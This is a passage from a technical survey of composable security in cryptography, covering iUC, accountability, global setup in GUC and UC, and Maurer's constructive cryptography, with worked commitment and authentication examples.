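The authors of *iUC*, together with a fifth colleague, had proposed a general solution in 2016, which they built into the new framework. The designer specifies a set R of pairs (m, m′), where m is an urgent request and m′ a permitted answer. For the corruption question, R might contain

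(corrupted?, yes) and (corrupted?, no).

An environment is *responsive* if, whenever a protocol machine sends it such an m, the next message any protocol machine receives is a permitted m′, addressed to the machine that sent m. The environment may violate this only with negligible probability. Attackers and simulators must also be responsive when they run with a responsive environment. The security definition considers only responsive environments and attackers. In the signature example, the attacker has to say "valid" or "invalid" before he can corrupt Alice, and the functionality rejects the forgery.

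Composition still works because an environment can check its own answers against R, which is why R must be efficiently decidable. If an environment always answered properly in the real system but not in the ideal one, a variant could distinguish the two by stopping just before an improper answer and outputting 1. So if no responsive environment can tell the systems apart, an environment that is responsive in one is responsive in the other. The proof of the composition theorem can then move the simulator into the environment as before.

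If a simulator needs the environment's help to answer a request, it can send the environment only urgent requests until it has the answer, because after any other message the environment could activate the protocol.

The method applies to UC and GNUC as well as to the IITM model, and it reduces to the original definitions when R is empty. But if a designer mistakenly lists an ordinary network message in R, the attacker can no longer delay or suppress that message, so the proof does not cover attacks that real networks allow.

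### Roles, entities and the template

*iUC* (2019) supplies the conventions that the IITM model lacks, in the form of one template for all protocols, real or ideal.

A *role* is a piece of code with a particular task, such as signing or verifying. A machine implements one or more roles. An *entity* is a triple of a party ID, a session ID and a role, for example (Alice, 7, signer). Each running copy of a machine manages a set of entities, which share memory.

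The choice of sets determines what a copy represents. A real signature protocol might have separate copies for (Alice, 7, signer) and (Bob, 7, verifier), since they run on different computers. An ideal signature functionality puts both in one copy, so that the verifier can look up which messages the signer has signed. If Alice uses one key for all her sessions, one copy can manage (Alice, 7, signer), (Alice, 8, signer) and so on. UC and GNUC needed additional definitions and theorems for some of these arrangements.

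The template begins with the roles and the corruption model of the whole protocol. The designer can choose among five corruption models: incorruptible, static, dynamic with secure erasure of old data, dynamic without it, and custom. An attacker who corrupts an entity receives only its current memory if old data is securely erased, and otherwise receives the full history of its memory, messages and random choices.

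The rest of the template describes each machine. One field lists the roles that the machine calls as subroutines, and another lists its stored variables. The field *CheckID*, *iUC*'s version of CheckAddress, determines which entities a copy manages. Other fields contain the code that sets up a new copy or a new entity, and *Main* contains the protocol itself. Most fields are optional and have defaults.

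Four optional algorithms refine the corruption model. They determine whether the attacker may corrupt an entity, what data he then receives, which messages he may send in its name, and whether an entity he has not corrupted directly still counts as corrupted.

The last of these algorithms handles the auction. Alice's auction machine can query her channel machine's corruption status and report itself corrupted if the channel is. When the attacker corrupts the channel, the environment sees that Alice's auction machine is corrupted, and the simulator may corrupt her in the ideal auction. GNUC lets corruption pass only from callers down to subroutines, but here the status can also pass from a subroutine up to its caller. A designer who omits this rule gets stuck in the proof, just as in UC 2005.

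### A certificate authority written in the template

The ISO protocol needs a way for Alice and Bob to look up each other's public keys. *iUC* specifies an ideal certificate authority for this purpose, F_CA, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

```
Protocol F_CA
  Participating roles:  {registration, retrieval}
  Corruption model:     incorruptible

Machine for both roles
  Internal state:  keys, a table indexed by (party, session),
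                   empty at the start
  CheckID:         accept every entity
  Main:
    Register(key), from caller (p, s) to registration:
        if keys[p, s] is already filled, reply "failed"
        otherwise store key in keys[p, s], reply "success"
    Retrieve(p, s), from anyone to retrieval:
        reply with keys[p, s]
```

Because the two roles appear in one pair of braces, a single machine implements both, and retrieval can read what registration has stored. CheckID accepts every entity, so one copy of the machine serves the whole system. Without that line, each combination of party and session would get its own copy by default. Alice's key would then be stored in one copy, and Bob's request, sent to an entity in his own name, would go to another copy that doesn't have the key.

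The phrase "from anyone" includes the attacker, since public keys are public. Once a caller has registered a key, it stays in place, and a second attempt to register a key under the same name fails. No corruption algorithms appear because the authority cannot be corrupted.

When a designer combines protocols, she declares each role *public* or *private*. The environment and any other protocol can call a public role, but only roles within the combined protocol can call a private one. In the ISO example, retrieval is public and registration is private, and only the ideal signature functionality uses registration. If registration were public, the environment could register its own key under Alice's name before she registered hers, and Bob would accept the attacker's signatures.

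*iUC* proves that the ISO protocol, with ideal signatures and F_CA, realizes its ideal key exchange. The proof relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, that an efficient attacker who sees gˣ and gʸ cannot tell gˣʸ from a random group element. By the composition theorem, any signature scheme that resists forgery can then replace the ideal signatures, and the proof need not be repeated.

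### Is it sound, flexible and easy to use?

The *iUC* paper claims that the framework combines soundness, flexibility and usability in a way no earlier framework did. Soundness is the most straightforward of the three to support, because the full version of the paper translates every template into machines of the IITM model, whose theorems then apply without new proofs. *iUC* also inherits the IITM model's requirement that the designer show that a composed protocol runs in polynomial time.

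The ISO protocol case study is good evidence of *iUC*'s flexibility, because earlier analyses in composable frameworks either changed the protocol or had to define a corruption model and other basics by hand. Rausch's doctoral thesis, *Simple and flexible universal composability* (2020), extends the case study to several key exchange protocols and describes the result as the first faithful analysis of these unmodified protocols in a universal composability setting. *iUC* can also express a simplified version of UC made for secure multiparty computation, in which parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs.

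Usability is harder to judge. *iUC: Flexible Universal Composability Made Simple* does not claim that its specifications are shorter than the informal ones common in the literature, which often omit details such as the exact effect of corruption. The conference paper had room for only one specification from the ISO example, F_CA, and left the rest to the full version. *iUC* compares favourably with complete specifications in other frameworks, but few authors write those.

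Whether a designer who knows only the published paper finds *iUC* easier than UC remains open, because the evidence comes mostly from the people who built the framework. The publication list on the University of Stuttgart's *Universal Composability* page runs to 2026 and includes papers on electronic voting, password-hardened encryption and adaptor signatures, which reveal a secret when someone completes them. All the papers listed since 2016 have Küsters or Rausch among their authors. Many of their co-authors come from outside the original team, so other cryptographers can evidently use these tools when working with an expert.

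### Security that identifies the culprit

The specifications so far either rule out an attack or leave it outside the guarantee. Many systems instead rely on *accountability*. A party may be able to break a security property, but doing so leaves evidence that identifies that party, which then faces a fine or exclusion. *AUC*, by Graf, Küsters and Rausch, extends composable security to such guarantees. It uses iUC for its definitions, but the method also works in UC, GNUC and other frameworks.

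Their method modifies an ideal functionality so that the attacker may break a chosen property at any time in exchange for a *verdict* that names culprits. A new role, the *judge*, accepts the verdict only if it is fair, meaning that it blames no honest party. A verdict is a logical formula. For example,

dis(Carol) ∧ (dis(Dave) ∨ dis(Erin))

says that Carol was dishonest and that at least one of Dave and Erin was too. The judge evaluates it by checking who is corrupted at that moment. If the attacker controls Carol and Erin, the formula is true and he may break the property. If he controls only Carol, it is false and the property holds.

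In the real protocol, the judge is a procedure that examines evidence, such as contradictory signed messages. A *public* judge uses only public information, so anyone can repeat its work. A *local* judge belongs to one participant and can also use that participant's private data. In an electronic election, for example, Alice can tell that her ballot is missing from the public board, but outsiders cannot. Because Alice may lie, her local judge counts as corrupted whenever she is corrupted.

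A protocol can also combine prevention with accountability. Some systems for agreeing on a shared record guarantee consistency as long as more than two thirds of the participants are honest. If that assumption fails, an additional layer can identify those responsible. Graf and colleagues distinguish both kinds of property from those that rest on assumptions that always hold in the analysis. The modified functionality can include all three kinds.

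Graf and colleagues revisit the ISO key exchange in one of their case studies. F_CA cannot be corrupted, and no one can register a false key for an honest party, which is more than real certificate authorities can guarantee. Graf and colleagues replace it with a system based on certificate transparency logs, public records in which a falsely issued certificate can be found. The attacker can now create a certificate in Alice's name and impersonate her to Bob, but only if the judge obtains a fair verdict against those who made it possible. They say that every earlier analysis of this protocol in a universal composability model assumed either that the parties already had each other's keys or that such false certificates were impossible.

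## Shared setup and generalized UC

Plain UC's composition theorem does not cover the certificate authority in the ISO proof, because that authority serves every session of every party. Under the theorem, a designer who needs a key directory or a *common reference string* (a public random string that all parties trust) must give each session its own copy, but in practice people set up one directory and use it for everything. They usually cannot avoid setup, since most two-party tasks have no UC-secure protocol without trusted help.

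### The simulator's trapdoor

Commitment is one of these tasks. Alice commits to a value and later opens the commitment to reveal it. Until she opens it, Bob must learn only that she has committed, and she must not be able to change the value.

Suppose the reference string is g = 2 and h = 16, with all arithmetic modulo 23. To commit to a number m, Alice picks a random r between 0 and 10 and sends gᵐhʳ. If m = 3 and r = 5, she sends 2. The commitment hides m because each m from 0 to 10 has exactly one r that produces 2. To open it, Alice reveals 3 and 5, and Bob checks the calculation.

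Anyone who knows that 16 = 2⁴ can find other openings. For example, m = 7 and r = 4 also give 2, because 3 + 4 × 5 and 7 + 4 × 4 are both 23. The exponent 4 is a *trapdoor*. With realistically large numbers, nobody can calculate the trapdoor from g and h, so the scheme is safe if whoever chose g and h forgets it.

In plain UC, the ideal system contains no reference string, because the ideal commitment functionality does not need one. The simulator generates the string itself, so it knows the trapdoor. It can show the environment a commitment before it knows Alice's value and later open the commitment to that value. A UC-secure protocol needs a further trapdoor, which lets the simulator read the value in a dishonest Alice's commitment. The argument is sound if a single session uses the string.

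### A proof that Alice cannot deny

The argument fails when the string is public. Suppose Alice wants to buy Bob's house and gives him a *zero-knowledge proof* that she holds the key to an account with enough money. The proof convinces Bob of this and reveals nothing else. Alice doesn't want Bob to be able to convince anyone else. In the ideal system, a trusted party checks her key and informs Bob, who can then tell the tax office about the account but can't prove his claim.

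In the real system, Alice might send Bob a proof that anyone can check against the reference string. In one standard design, it proves the statement "I know the key to this account, or I know the trapdoor" without showing which half is true. The simulator generates its own reference string and knows the trapdoor, so it can produce such proofs without Alice's key, and the protocol is UC-secure. But nobody knows the trapdoor of the published string, so if Bob forwards Alice's proof to the tax office, the office can conclude that it came from someone who knows the key.

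Rafael Pass pointed out this loss of *deniability* in 2003. *Universally Composable Security with Global Setup* (Canetti, Dodis and colleagues, 2007) relates it to the resources a simulation requires. If Bob could obtain those resources, he could have forged the transcript, so Alice can plausibly deny having taken part. But Bob must not be able to obtain a trapdoor for the published string, since anyone who had it could break the protocol for all its users. Digital signatures raise the same difficulty, because a message signed under Alice's registered key is evidence Bob can show to others, whereas an ideal authenticated channel leaves him with none.

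Shared setup can undermine more than deniability. Canetti and colleagues mention a commitment protocol that is UC-secure for a single session but *malleable* when two sessions use the same string, meaning an attacker can turn Alice's commitment into a related one of his own. With the numbers above, if Alice commits to a bid of 3 by sending 2, the attacker can double her message and send 4 as his own commitment. When she reveals 3 and 5, he can validly open his commitment with 4 and 5, outbidding her by one without having known her bid in advance.

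In *A note on universal composable zero knowledge in common reference string model*, Yao, Yao and Zhao (2007) asked whether zero-knowledge proofs lose anything besides deniability when the reference string is shared. According to González and Hevia's *A Second Note on the Feasibility of Generalized Universal Composability* (2016), the 2007 paper showed that a shared string can also compromise the guarantee that a successful prover knows the secret.

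### Joint state

Canetti and Rabin gave the first answer in 2003 with a theorem for *joint state*. The designer treats all sessions that share a setup as one large protocol and proves it secure. The theorem then lets this protocol replace the separate sessions, so she can design the surrounding system as if each session had its own setup. For instance, Alice can use one signing key for all her sessions if every message she signs includes its session ID.

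The designer must know in advance which protocols will share the setup and make them compatible. The theorem gives no guarantee if someone later writes another program that uses the same key or string, perhaps to break the first protocol. It also doesn't cover Alice's case with the tax office, because an outsider there reads the same reference string.

### The generalized definition

Canetti and colleagues respond by changing two things in the definition of UC. First, they introduce *shared functionalities*, written Ḡ, which accept calls from any session. A shared functionality is part of both the real and the ideal system, so the simulator cannot replace it with its own version. Second, the environment becomes *unconstrained*. It may start any programs it likes, including further sessions of the protocol under test and programs written to interfere with it through Ḡ. It still cannot touch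 the network traffic of the tested sessions except through the attacker. Protocol π *GUC-emulates* φ if

∀A ∃S ∀E : | Pr[GEXEC(π, A, E) = 1] − Pr[GEXEC(φ, S, E) = 1] | is negligible in k,

where GEXEC is the output of an unconstrained environment E.

Alice's proof to Bob fails this test. The environment gets the reference string directly from Ḡ, so it can detect whether the simulator uses a different one. If the simulator uses the right one, it lacks the trapdoor and cannot produce the proof. A GUC simulator has no powers that Bob lacks, apart from what the specification gives it, so Bob could forge any transcript of a GUC-secure protocol. Walfish, a co-inventor of GUC, writes in the thesis *Enhanced Security Models for Network Protocols* that such protocols provide the same level of deniability as the specification they implement.

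The unconstrained environment makes proofs hard because the designer has to consider many sessions and arbitrary other programs at once. Canetti and colleagues therefore define *externalized UC* (EUC). Its environment tests a single session, as in plain UC, but may also call Ḡ. They claim that EUC and GUC are equivalent for protocols that share nothing with the outside except Ḡ.

The proof replaces the sessions one at a time, as in the composition theorem. For each replacement, a constrained environment internally runs everything except that session. When a program it is running calls Ḡ, the environment makes the call on the program's behalf. If Ḡ does nothing, the equivalence means that plain UC security implies GUC security for protocols that share nothing.

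### Why a public string is not enough

Canetti and colleagues prove that, under the stricter GUC definition, no two-party protocol realizes ideal commitment if its only setup is a global reference string, even over authenticated channels. The ideal functionality takes a bit b from Alice, notifies Bob that she has committed, and reveals b to him when she later requests it.

Suppose such a protocol exists, and first consider a dishonest Alice who follows its instructions for some bit b. In the ideal system, the simulator has to give the functionality a bit on her behalf before she opens the commitment. If this bit differs from b, Bob will later receive the wrong value, and the environment will distinguish the ideal system from the real one. The simulator must therefore be able to determine b from Alice's messages and the public string.

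Now let Alice be honest and Bob dishonest. The environment gives Alice a random bit to commit to. The attacker, who controls Bob, runs a copy of the simulator as if Alice were dishonest. He passes Alice's messages to the copy and sends her its replies as Bob's. When the copy outputs a bit, the attacker reports it to the environment. In the real system this bit is correct except with negligible probability, so the attacker learns Alice's bit before she opens the commitment.

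In the ideal system the functionality has revealed only that Alice has committed, so any simulator guesses her bit correctly with probability 1/2. The environment's advantage is close to 1/2, which contradicts the assumption that the protocol is secure.

The same attack fails against a protocol with a private reference string, because the simulator can read Alice's bit only if she uses a string that it made up, and in the real system she uses the genuine one. With a global string, the simulator and the attacker have the same information. The proof therefore extends to every setup that gives the parties only information the environment can also obtain. Canetti and colleagues point out that this includes a public *random oracle*, an idealized hash function that returns a random string for each new query and the same string whenever that query is repeated.

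### A trapdoor for each party

To avoid this result, a setup has to give parties some private information. In the *augmented common reference string*, a trusted authority publishes one string and keeps a master secret. On request, it gives a corrupted party the secret key for that party's identity. Honest parties never need their keys, so for them the setup works like an ordinary reference string.

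The commitment protocol of Canetti and colleagues uses commitments addressed to a named party. Someone who holds that party's secret key can open such a commitment to any value, and for everyone else it is binding. Alice commits to a bit b as follows:

1. Bob picks a random ρ₁ and sends Alice a commitment to it, addressed to her.
2. Alice replies with a random ρ₂.
3. Bob opens his commitment. Both now use ρ = ρ₁ρ₂ as a public encryption key. Because ρ is random, nobody knows the matching decryption key.
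4. Alice sends a commitment to b, addressed to Bob. If b = 0, she adds the opening, encrypted under ρ. If b = 1, she adds a random string, which looks the same.

To open the commitment, Alice reveals b and the random choices she made, and Bob checks them.

If Alice is dishonest, the simulator may use her secret key. In step 3 it opens Bob's commitment to a ρ₁ chosen so that it can decrypt messages encrypted under ρ. It then decrypts the extra string from step 4 to learn the bit. If Bob is dishonest, the simulator uses his key to make a commitment that it can open either way. It encrypts the opening for 0, and if the bit turns out to be 1, it claims the encryption is a random string.

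The attack from the impossibility proof no longer works, because an attacker who controls Bob would have to run the simulator for a dishonest Alice. That simulator needs Alice's key, and the authority gives the attacker only Bob's. The protocol is also deniable, because Bob could obtain his own key and fabricate the whole conversation.

Canetti and colleagues use commitment to build protocols for practically any task. These protocols are secure even if the attacker decides during the run which parties to corrupt, provided that corrupting a party affects all of its machines. The commitments stay secure even if the master secret leaks after the commitment phase. An older setup, in which each party registers a public key and can access the matching secret key, also works, but the existing protocol for it is secure only if the attacker decides at the start which parties to corrupt.

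The model's authority refuses to give honest parties their keys, although a real authority cannot tell who is honest. Canetti and colleagues consider this difference harmless if people who have a key keep it secret. The original constructions were also slow, which was a more practical obstacle. In *Efficient Constructions of Composable Commitments and Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Dodis, Shoup and Walfish call them "rather inefficient" and replace them with much faster ones.

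### The disputed attack

Yao, Yao and Zhao (2009), in *A note on the feasibility of generalised universal composability*, objected that these results implicitly limit the attacker's access to other protocols. They proposed *full universal composability* (FUC), which González and Hevia reconstruct as a variant of UC where the attacker himself can start other protocols and controls all their traffic.

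Their evidence was an attack on a zero-knowledge protocol built from the commitments above. The prover in this protocol shows that she knows a route that visits every node of a network exactly once and returns to its start. Yao and colleagues designed a second protocol that is identical except that the verifier chooses ρ alone, without steps 1 to 3. The attacker controls the prover in the first protocol and the verifier in the second, and exploits the resemblance to convince the first protocol's verifier, supposedly without knowing a route.

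González and Hevia translate the attack into GUC and construct a simulator for it. The simulator uses the corrupted prover's key to steer the choice of ρ, decrypts the commitments in the proof, works out the route and gives it to the ideal functionality, which accepts it. The second protocol also reveals its route, because a dishonest verifier can choose a ρ for which he knows the decryption key. An attacker can therefore get the route from that protocol, whatever is proved about the first one.

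The reply convincingly answers this particular attack. FUC's extra power also seems to add little, since the environment in GUC can start the same programs and coordinate them with the attacker. González and Hevia found the description of FUC very informal and had to make it more precise themselves, so they could not determine whether another reading of it is stronger than GUC. They report that Canetti had taken the attack seriously in 2007, as a sign that some protocols inevitably share more than public information.

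### Global setup inside plain UC

GUC's own definition had a more serious problem, which Badertscher, Canetti and colleagues describe in an appendix to their 2020 paper. Suppose the protocol under test is the secure channel chan, with session ID monday-orders. An unconstrained environment can start another machine that runs the real chan under the same session ID. In the real system, this machine belongs to the tested session and can communicate with it. In the ideal system, the tested session runs different code, so the machine cannot communicate with it. The environment can therefore tell the systems apart even though chan has no weakness. Forbidding the environment from starting such machines does not help, because it can start another program that starts them.

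The definition of EUC does not have this fault, but its composition theorem relies on GUC. The proof of their claimed equivalence also has gaps. A program inside the constrained environment may have the same session ID as the tested session, and the environment is not allowed to call Ḡ in the name of that session's parties. The proof also describes each intermediate system in two ways, with a different session running outside the environment in each. The 2007 paper does not show that Ḡ behaves the same in both cases, as the proof requires. Badertscher and colleagues think that showing this may be possible but not trivial.

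They also had practical complaints. A designer had to work in GUC throughout an analysis, even in parts that never used the shared setup, and nobody updated GUC as Canetti kept revising UC.

Their solution works within plain UC. They define a wrapper M[π, γ] that contains one session of the protocol π and any number of sessions of the shared setup γ. From outside, the wrapper looks like a single session of an ordinary UC protocol that shares nothing with other sessions. The environment addresses the parts inside by the labels MAIN and GLOBAL, which don't reveal whether the code is real or ideal. The protocol π emulates φ *in the presence of* γ if M[π, γ] emulates M[φ, γ] in plain UC.

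Under the new theorem, a larger protocol ρ can then replace all its calls to φ with calls to π, even if ρ and all the copies use the same γ. For each copy of φ in turn, the proof puts the wrapper around that copy and γ, uses the plain UC theorem to replace φ with π inside, and removes the wrapper. The environment cannot detect any of these steps.

One of the theorem's conditions is that the setup must neither create machines by sending them output nor call φ itself. Reference strings, ledgers and clocks satisfy this condition, but a global channel that delivers messages to any recipient the sender names does not.

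The designer must also state which identities the environment may claim when it calls the setup. Badertscher and colleagues give the example of a global clock that starts the next round once every honest party has reported that it is finished. If the environment could report in Alice's name, the clock would advance while she was still working, and a protocol that relies on synchronized rounds would fail. They therefore prohibit the environment from using the identity of a party in the system. They expect that most published EUC proofs could carry over once such assumptions are explicit.

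### Replacing the setup itself

The 2020 theorem lets one replace the protocols around a setup, but the setup itself must stay the same. This was enough when designers expected a trusted authority to run the setup, but now a blockchain protocol such as Bitcoin may take the place of an ideal ledger. *On the (Ir)Replaceability of Global Setups* (Badertscher, Hesse and Zikas, 2021) showed that a proof that uses the ideal ledger may not hold for Bitcoin, even if Bitcoin realizes that ledger.

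Suppose an ideal ledger lets the attacker reorder transactions before they are recorded. A protocol submits Alice's transactions smallest first, so "bread 2" comes before "apples 5". Its specification sorts them alphabetically, which puts "apples 5" first. The protocol still realizes the specification, because the simulator can use the attacker's power to reorder transactions so that the ledger shows the same order as in the real system.

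If this ledger is replaced with one that keeps transactions in the order of submission, the proof no longer holds, even though the new ledger is more secure. The new ledger realizes the old one, since it only takes away the attacker's power to reorder transactions. But the simulator loses that power too, so it cannot prevent the environment from seeing "bread 2" first in the real system and "apples 5" first in the ideal one.

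Emulation limits what an attacker can do to the new setup but does not guarantee that he can do everything the old one allowed. The 2021 paper gives three conditions under which the replacement is safe:

- The two setups are equivalent, so that the new one also preserves every power the attacker had. Canetti, Shahaf and Vald had proved a version of this result in GUC in 2016.
- The simulator uses the setup only in ways that are open to honest parties, for example by submitting transactions and reading the ledger.
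- The simulator uses some of the attacker's powers, but only those that the new setup preserves.

The first condition is too strict for most blockchains. The other two depend on the simulator in each proof, so nobody can certify a setup as replaceable by looking at the setup alone. As an alternative, Badertscher and colleagues consider specifying an ideal ledger that matches Bitcoin exactly. A proof based on it would be safe for Bitcoin but would not apply to any other blockchain.

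### Shared state in the IITM model

The IITM model needed no extension for shared setup. A machine that serves all sessions, such as Alice's signing machine or F_CA, becomes a global setup once the environment can also call it. It must then be available in the ideal system too, and the ordinary composition theorem applies.

Badertscher and colleagues acknowledge that in models with fixed connections, including the IITM model and RSIM, a theorem for shared setup follows immediately from the ordinary composition theorem. They showed the same for a restricted version of UC. Their criticism concerns systems in which sessions form during the run, such as secure connections between people who meet online. The IITM model can express these systems, but the designer can divide them only along the tapes she defined. If the sessions share state, she has to analyse all of them together, whereas with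 the 2020 theorem she can analyse one session alongside the shared setup.

This criticism comes from UC's side, but it fits the ISO case study, where the proof had to cover arbitrarily many sessions at once. That proof was also for the unmodified protocol. The 2020 theorem makes single-session proofs possible, but it requires the wrapper, the condition on the setup and the rules about identities, none of which the IITM model needs.

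### Global random oracles and generic groups

Much of the recent work on global setup concerns hash functions. In a proof with a private random oracle, the simulator answers the attacker's queries itself, so it can see them and choose convenient answers. With a global oracle the simulator can do neither, and the impossibility result for commitment applies.

Canetti, Jain and Scafuro therefore proposed an *observable* global random oracle in 2014. It lets the simulator look up queries that outsiders make about its session, but not control the answers. Other versions give the simulator different powers. People adopted global oracles because real protocols all use the same hash function, but two proofs that assume different versions do not automatically combine. Badertscher, Hesse and Zikas offer their replacement conditions as a way to check whether one oracle can serve both proofs.

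*GUC-Secure Commitments via Random Oracles* (2022), which uses the GUC formulation, shows that the observable oracle does not allow commitment with one message to commit and one to open. In outline, the simulator has to send a commitment before it knows the bit and then be able to open it to either value. Bob has sent nothing from which the simulator could extract a trapdoor, and it cannot choose the oracle's answers. If it succeeded anyway, a dishonest Alice could use the same method to open her own commitment to either bit.

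Another line of work idealizes the mathematical groups in which many protocols calculate. In a *generic group*, programs cannot examine the elements and have to ask an oracle to combine them. *The Brave New World of Global Generic Groups and UC-Secure Zero-Overhead SNARKs* (2024) makes such a group global, on the model of global random oracles, and uses it to prove that Groth16, a system for zero-knowledge proofs, is UC-secure without significant overhead. Designers had often preferred such systems with only a standalone security proof, because the usual ways to achieve UC security made them slower or their zero-knowledge proofs longer. The paper states its result as security in UC, not GUC.

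## Constructive cryptography: defining security without a machine model

The frameworks described so far all start from a model of a computer. They fix how programs exchange messages, who may start new programs and how long each may run, and then define security for systems of such programs. Most disagreements about them concern these choices and have little to do with how a real system is compared with an ideal one. *Abstract Cryptography* (Maurer and Renner, 2011) instead starts from a few axioms about systems that can be connected to each other. It derives a definition of security and a composition theorem from these axioms, and adds programs and running times only where a proof needs them.

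Maurer and Renner model their theory on algebra. A theorem about groups holds for the integers under addition and for the points of an elliptic curve, without a separate proof for each. Likewise, a theorem about abstract systems holds for any concrete systems that obey the axioms. The top level of their theory contains only systems and the rules for connecting them. The next level down covers systems that exchange discrete messages, followed by programs with running times, and then timing and physical effects such as side channels. They add that many papers written from the bottom up are not fully precise, and that some get the details wrong.

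Maurer and Renner called the general theory *abstract cryptography*, and Maurer uses *constructive cryptography* for its application to ordinary tasks such as encryption. Later papers use both names for much the same thing.

### Resources, converters and distance

A *resource* is a system with several labelled *interfaces*, typically A for Alice, B for Bob and E for an eavesdropper. Ideal functionalities are resources, and so are the things a protocol starts with, such as a network or a shared key.

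A *converter* is a system with an inside and an outside. The inside connects to one interface of a resource, and the outside takes that interface's place, so the result is again a resource with the same interface labels. We write αᴬR for the resource R with converter α attached at interface A. Alice's encryption program and a simulator are both converters.

A *distinguisher* connects to all the interfaces of a resource and outputs a bit. It combines the roles of the environment and the attacker in UC. The *distance* d(R, S) is the largest advantage that any distinguisher in a chosen class has in telling R from S.

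Maurer (2012), in *Constructive Cryptography*, needs only these rules:

- Converters at different interfaces commute, so αᴬβᴮR = βᴮαᴬR.
- A neutral converter leaves every resource as it is.
- Distance is symmetric, d(R, R) = 0, and d(R, T) ≤ d(R, S) + d(S, T). The last condition is the triangle inequality.
- Attaching the same converter to two resources cannot increase their distance, so d(αᴬR, αᴬS) ≤ d(R, S). Placing the same resource T beside both cannot increase it either.

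The last rule replaces the central step of the UC proof. Combining α with a distinguisher that tells αᴬR from αᴬS gives a distinguisher that tells R from S equally well.

### What it means to construct a resource

One-time-pad encryption needs two resources, which Alice and Bob have side by side, written KEY ‖ AUT. KEY gives both of them the same random string and gives E nothing. AUT is the authenticated channel from the first section, and the goal, SEC, is the secure channel. With enc and dec for the programs that XOR a string with the key, Maurer writes the security of the one-time pad as

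decᴮ encᴬ (KEY ‖ AUT) ≡ simᴱ SEC,

where ≡ means that both sides behave identically and sim is the coin-tossing simulator from the first section. Over an insecure channel, E can also XOR any string into the message, but she can do nothing else to it, such as swap its two halves.

The general definition has two conditions. A protocol π = (π₁, π₂), with π₁ for Alice and π₂ for Bob, *constructs* S from R within ε if

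d(π₁ᴬπ₂ᴮ⊥ᴱR, ⊥ᴱS) ≤ ε, and

d(π₁ᴬπ₂ᴮR, σᴱS) ≤ ε for some converter σ.

The converter ⊥ closes interface E and puts the resource in the state it has when no attacker is present. Maurer calls the two conditions availability and security. Availability is necessary because many ideal channels let the attacker delete messages. Without it, a wire that never delivers anything would construct such a channel, since the simulator could delete every message.

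In constructive cryptography, an encryption scheme is a pair of converters, and secrecy is a property of the channel they produce. UC designers often write an ideal functionality for a signature scheme, as in the ISO key exchange proof. Maurer finds this surprising because a signature scheme is also a pair of converters, not a resource.

### The composition proof

Suppose π constructs S from R within ε, using the simulator σ, and π′ constructs T from S within ε′, using σ′. Leaving out the interface labels, security gives d(πR, σS) ≤ ε and d(π′S, σ′T) ≤ ε′. Attach π′ to both resources in the first inequality and σ to both in the second:

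d(π′πR, π′σS) ≤ ε

d(σπ′S, σσ′T) ≤ ε′

The resources π′σS and σπ′S are the same because π′ and σ sit at different interfaces. By the triangle inequality,

d(π′πR, σσ′T) ≤ ε + ε′.

So π′π constructs T from R within ε + ε′, with simulator σσ′. Availability follows in the same way, with ⊥ in place of the simulators.

A small calculation shows how the errors add up. Alice and Bob now have only two secret keys and an insecure channel, on which E can replace messages. They use one key to construct AUT and the other for the one-time pad. To construct AUT, Alice treats a message c as a number and sends it with the tag ac + b modulo a prime p. The random numbers a and b form the key. Bob's converter checks the tag on one incoming message and discards the message if the tag is wrong.

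In the first section's example, Alice encrypted 101 as 110, which is the number 6. With p = 11, a = 3 and b = 5, the tag is 23 modulo 11, which is 1. To flip the last bit and send 7, E needs the new tag, which is the old tag plus a. All 11 values of a are equally likely given what E has seen, so her forgery succeeds with probability 1/11. The simulator gets the ciphertext from AUT, makes up its own a and b, and blocks every altered message. The simulation fails only if a forgery would have succeeded, so the protocol constructs AUT within 1/11. The one-time pad then constructs SEC from AUT with error 0, so the total error is 1/11.

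With the prime p = 2⁶¹ − 1 and 60-bit messages, the total error is below 2⁻⁶⁰. A thousand messages with fresh keys use about 182,000 bits of key and have an error below 2⁻⁵¹, even against a distinguisher with unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice and Bob instead expand a 128-bit key with a pseudorandom generator, whose output no feasible distinguisher can tell from random bits with advantage above 2⁻⁴⁰. The generator constructs a long key from a short one, and by the composition theorem the total error is at most 2⁻⁴⁰ + 2⁻⁵¹ against feasible distinguishers.

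The theorem also allows any other resource T to run alongside, provided T belongs to the class of resources that the theory admits. Maurer gives the example of a machine that factors large numbers, which a theory of computational security has to exclude because it would break any protocol that relies on factoring being hard.

### Commitment in three equations

The notation also shortens the proof that commitment is impossible without setup. Let Com be the ideal commitment functionality from the last section, except that Alice may commit to any of k values and not only to a bit. Suppose π₁ and π₂ construct Com from a plain communication channel. Such a channel only connects the two converters, so Maurer and Renner leave it out of the formulas. Writing Alice's side on the left and Bob's on the right, with ≈ for a negligible distance, they get

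π₁π₂ ≈ Com if both are honest,

π₁ ≈ Com σ₂ if Bob is dishonest, and

π₂ ≈ σ₁ Com if Alice is dishonest.

Substituting the last two equations into the first gives

Com σ₂ σ₁ Com ≈ Com.

The left side consists of two commitment boxes with a program between them. A distinguisher commits to one of the k values at random and later opens the commitment. The program is told only that the left box contains something, and it must put a value into the right box before the left one opens. This value matches the committed one with probability 1/k, so the distinguisher's advantage is at least 1 − 1/k. For a single bit this is 1/2, the same as in the GUC proof.

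Substituting the third equation attaches σ₂ to both sides of it, so the argument requires distinguishers that can run the simulators. It fails if simulators may use more computing time than distinguishers have. Where it holds, it also rules out other resources that change when two copies are connected in a row. One example is a channel that delivers each message after exactly one minute, because two copies take at least two minutes. Maurer and Renner note that such a channel would let two people exchange secrets fairly.

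The slides for Maurer's 2012 talk *Abstract Cryptography and secure MPC* label these three conditions "abstract UC". The general theory adds a fourth for when both parties are dishonest, and requires a separate simulator at each interface. UC has one simulator because it has one attacker, which controls every dishonest party. With separate simulators, the theory can model parties who are dishonest for different reasons.

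For example, a criminal who has recorded a ciphertext can coerce Alice into handing over her key and then check what she sent. Alice's simulator has to imitate this without help from the other parties' simulators, so the ideal channel must allow for a button that lets her leak the message. The button may exist, but nobody is guaranteed to have it, because a guaranteed button would let Alice use encryption as a commitment, which is impossible. Maurer and Renner show that no protocol can use an authenticated channel and a secret key to construct a channel without such buttons.

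### Running time returns

The composition proof does not refer to running time, so it covers both information-theoretic and computational security. Information-theoretic security, meaning security against unlimited computing power, allows any system as a distinguisher, while computational security allows only feasible ones.

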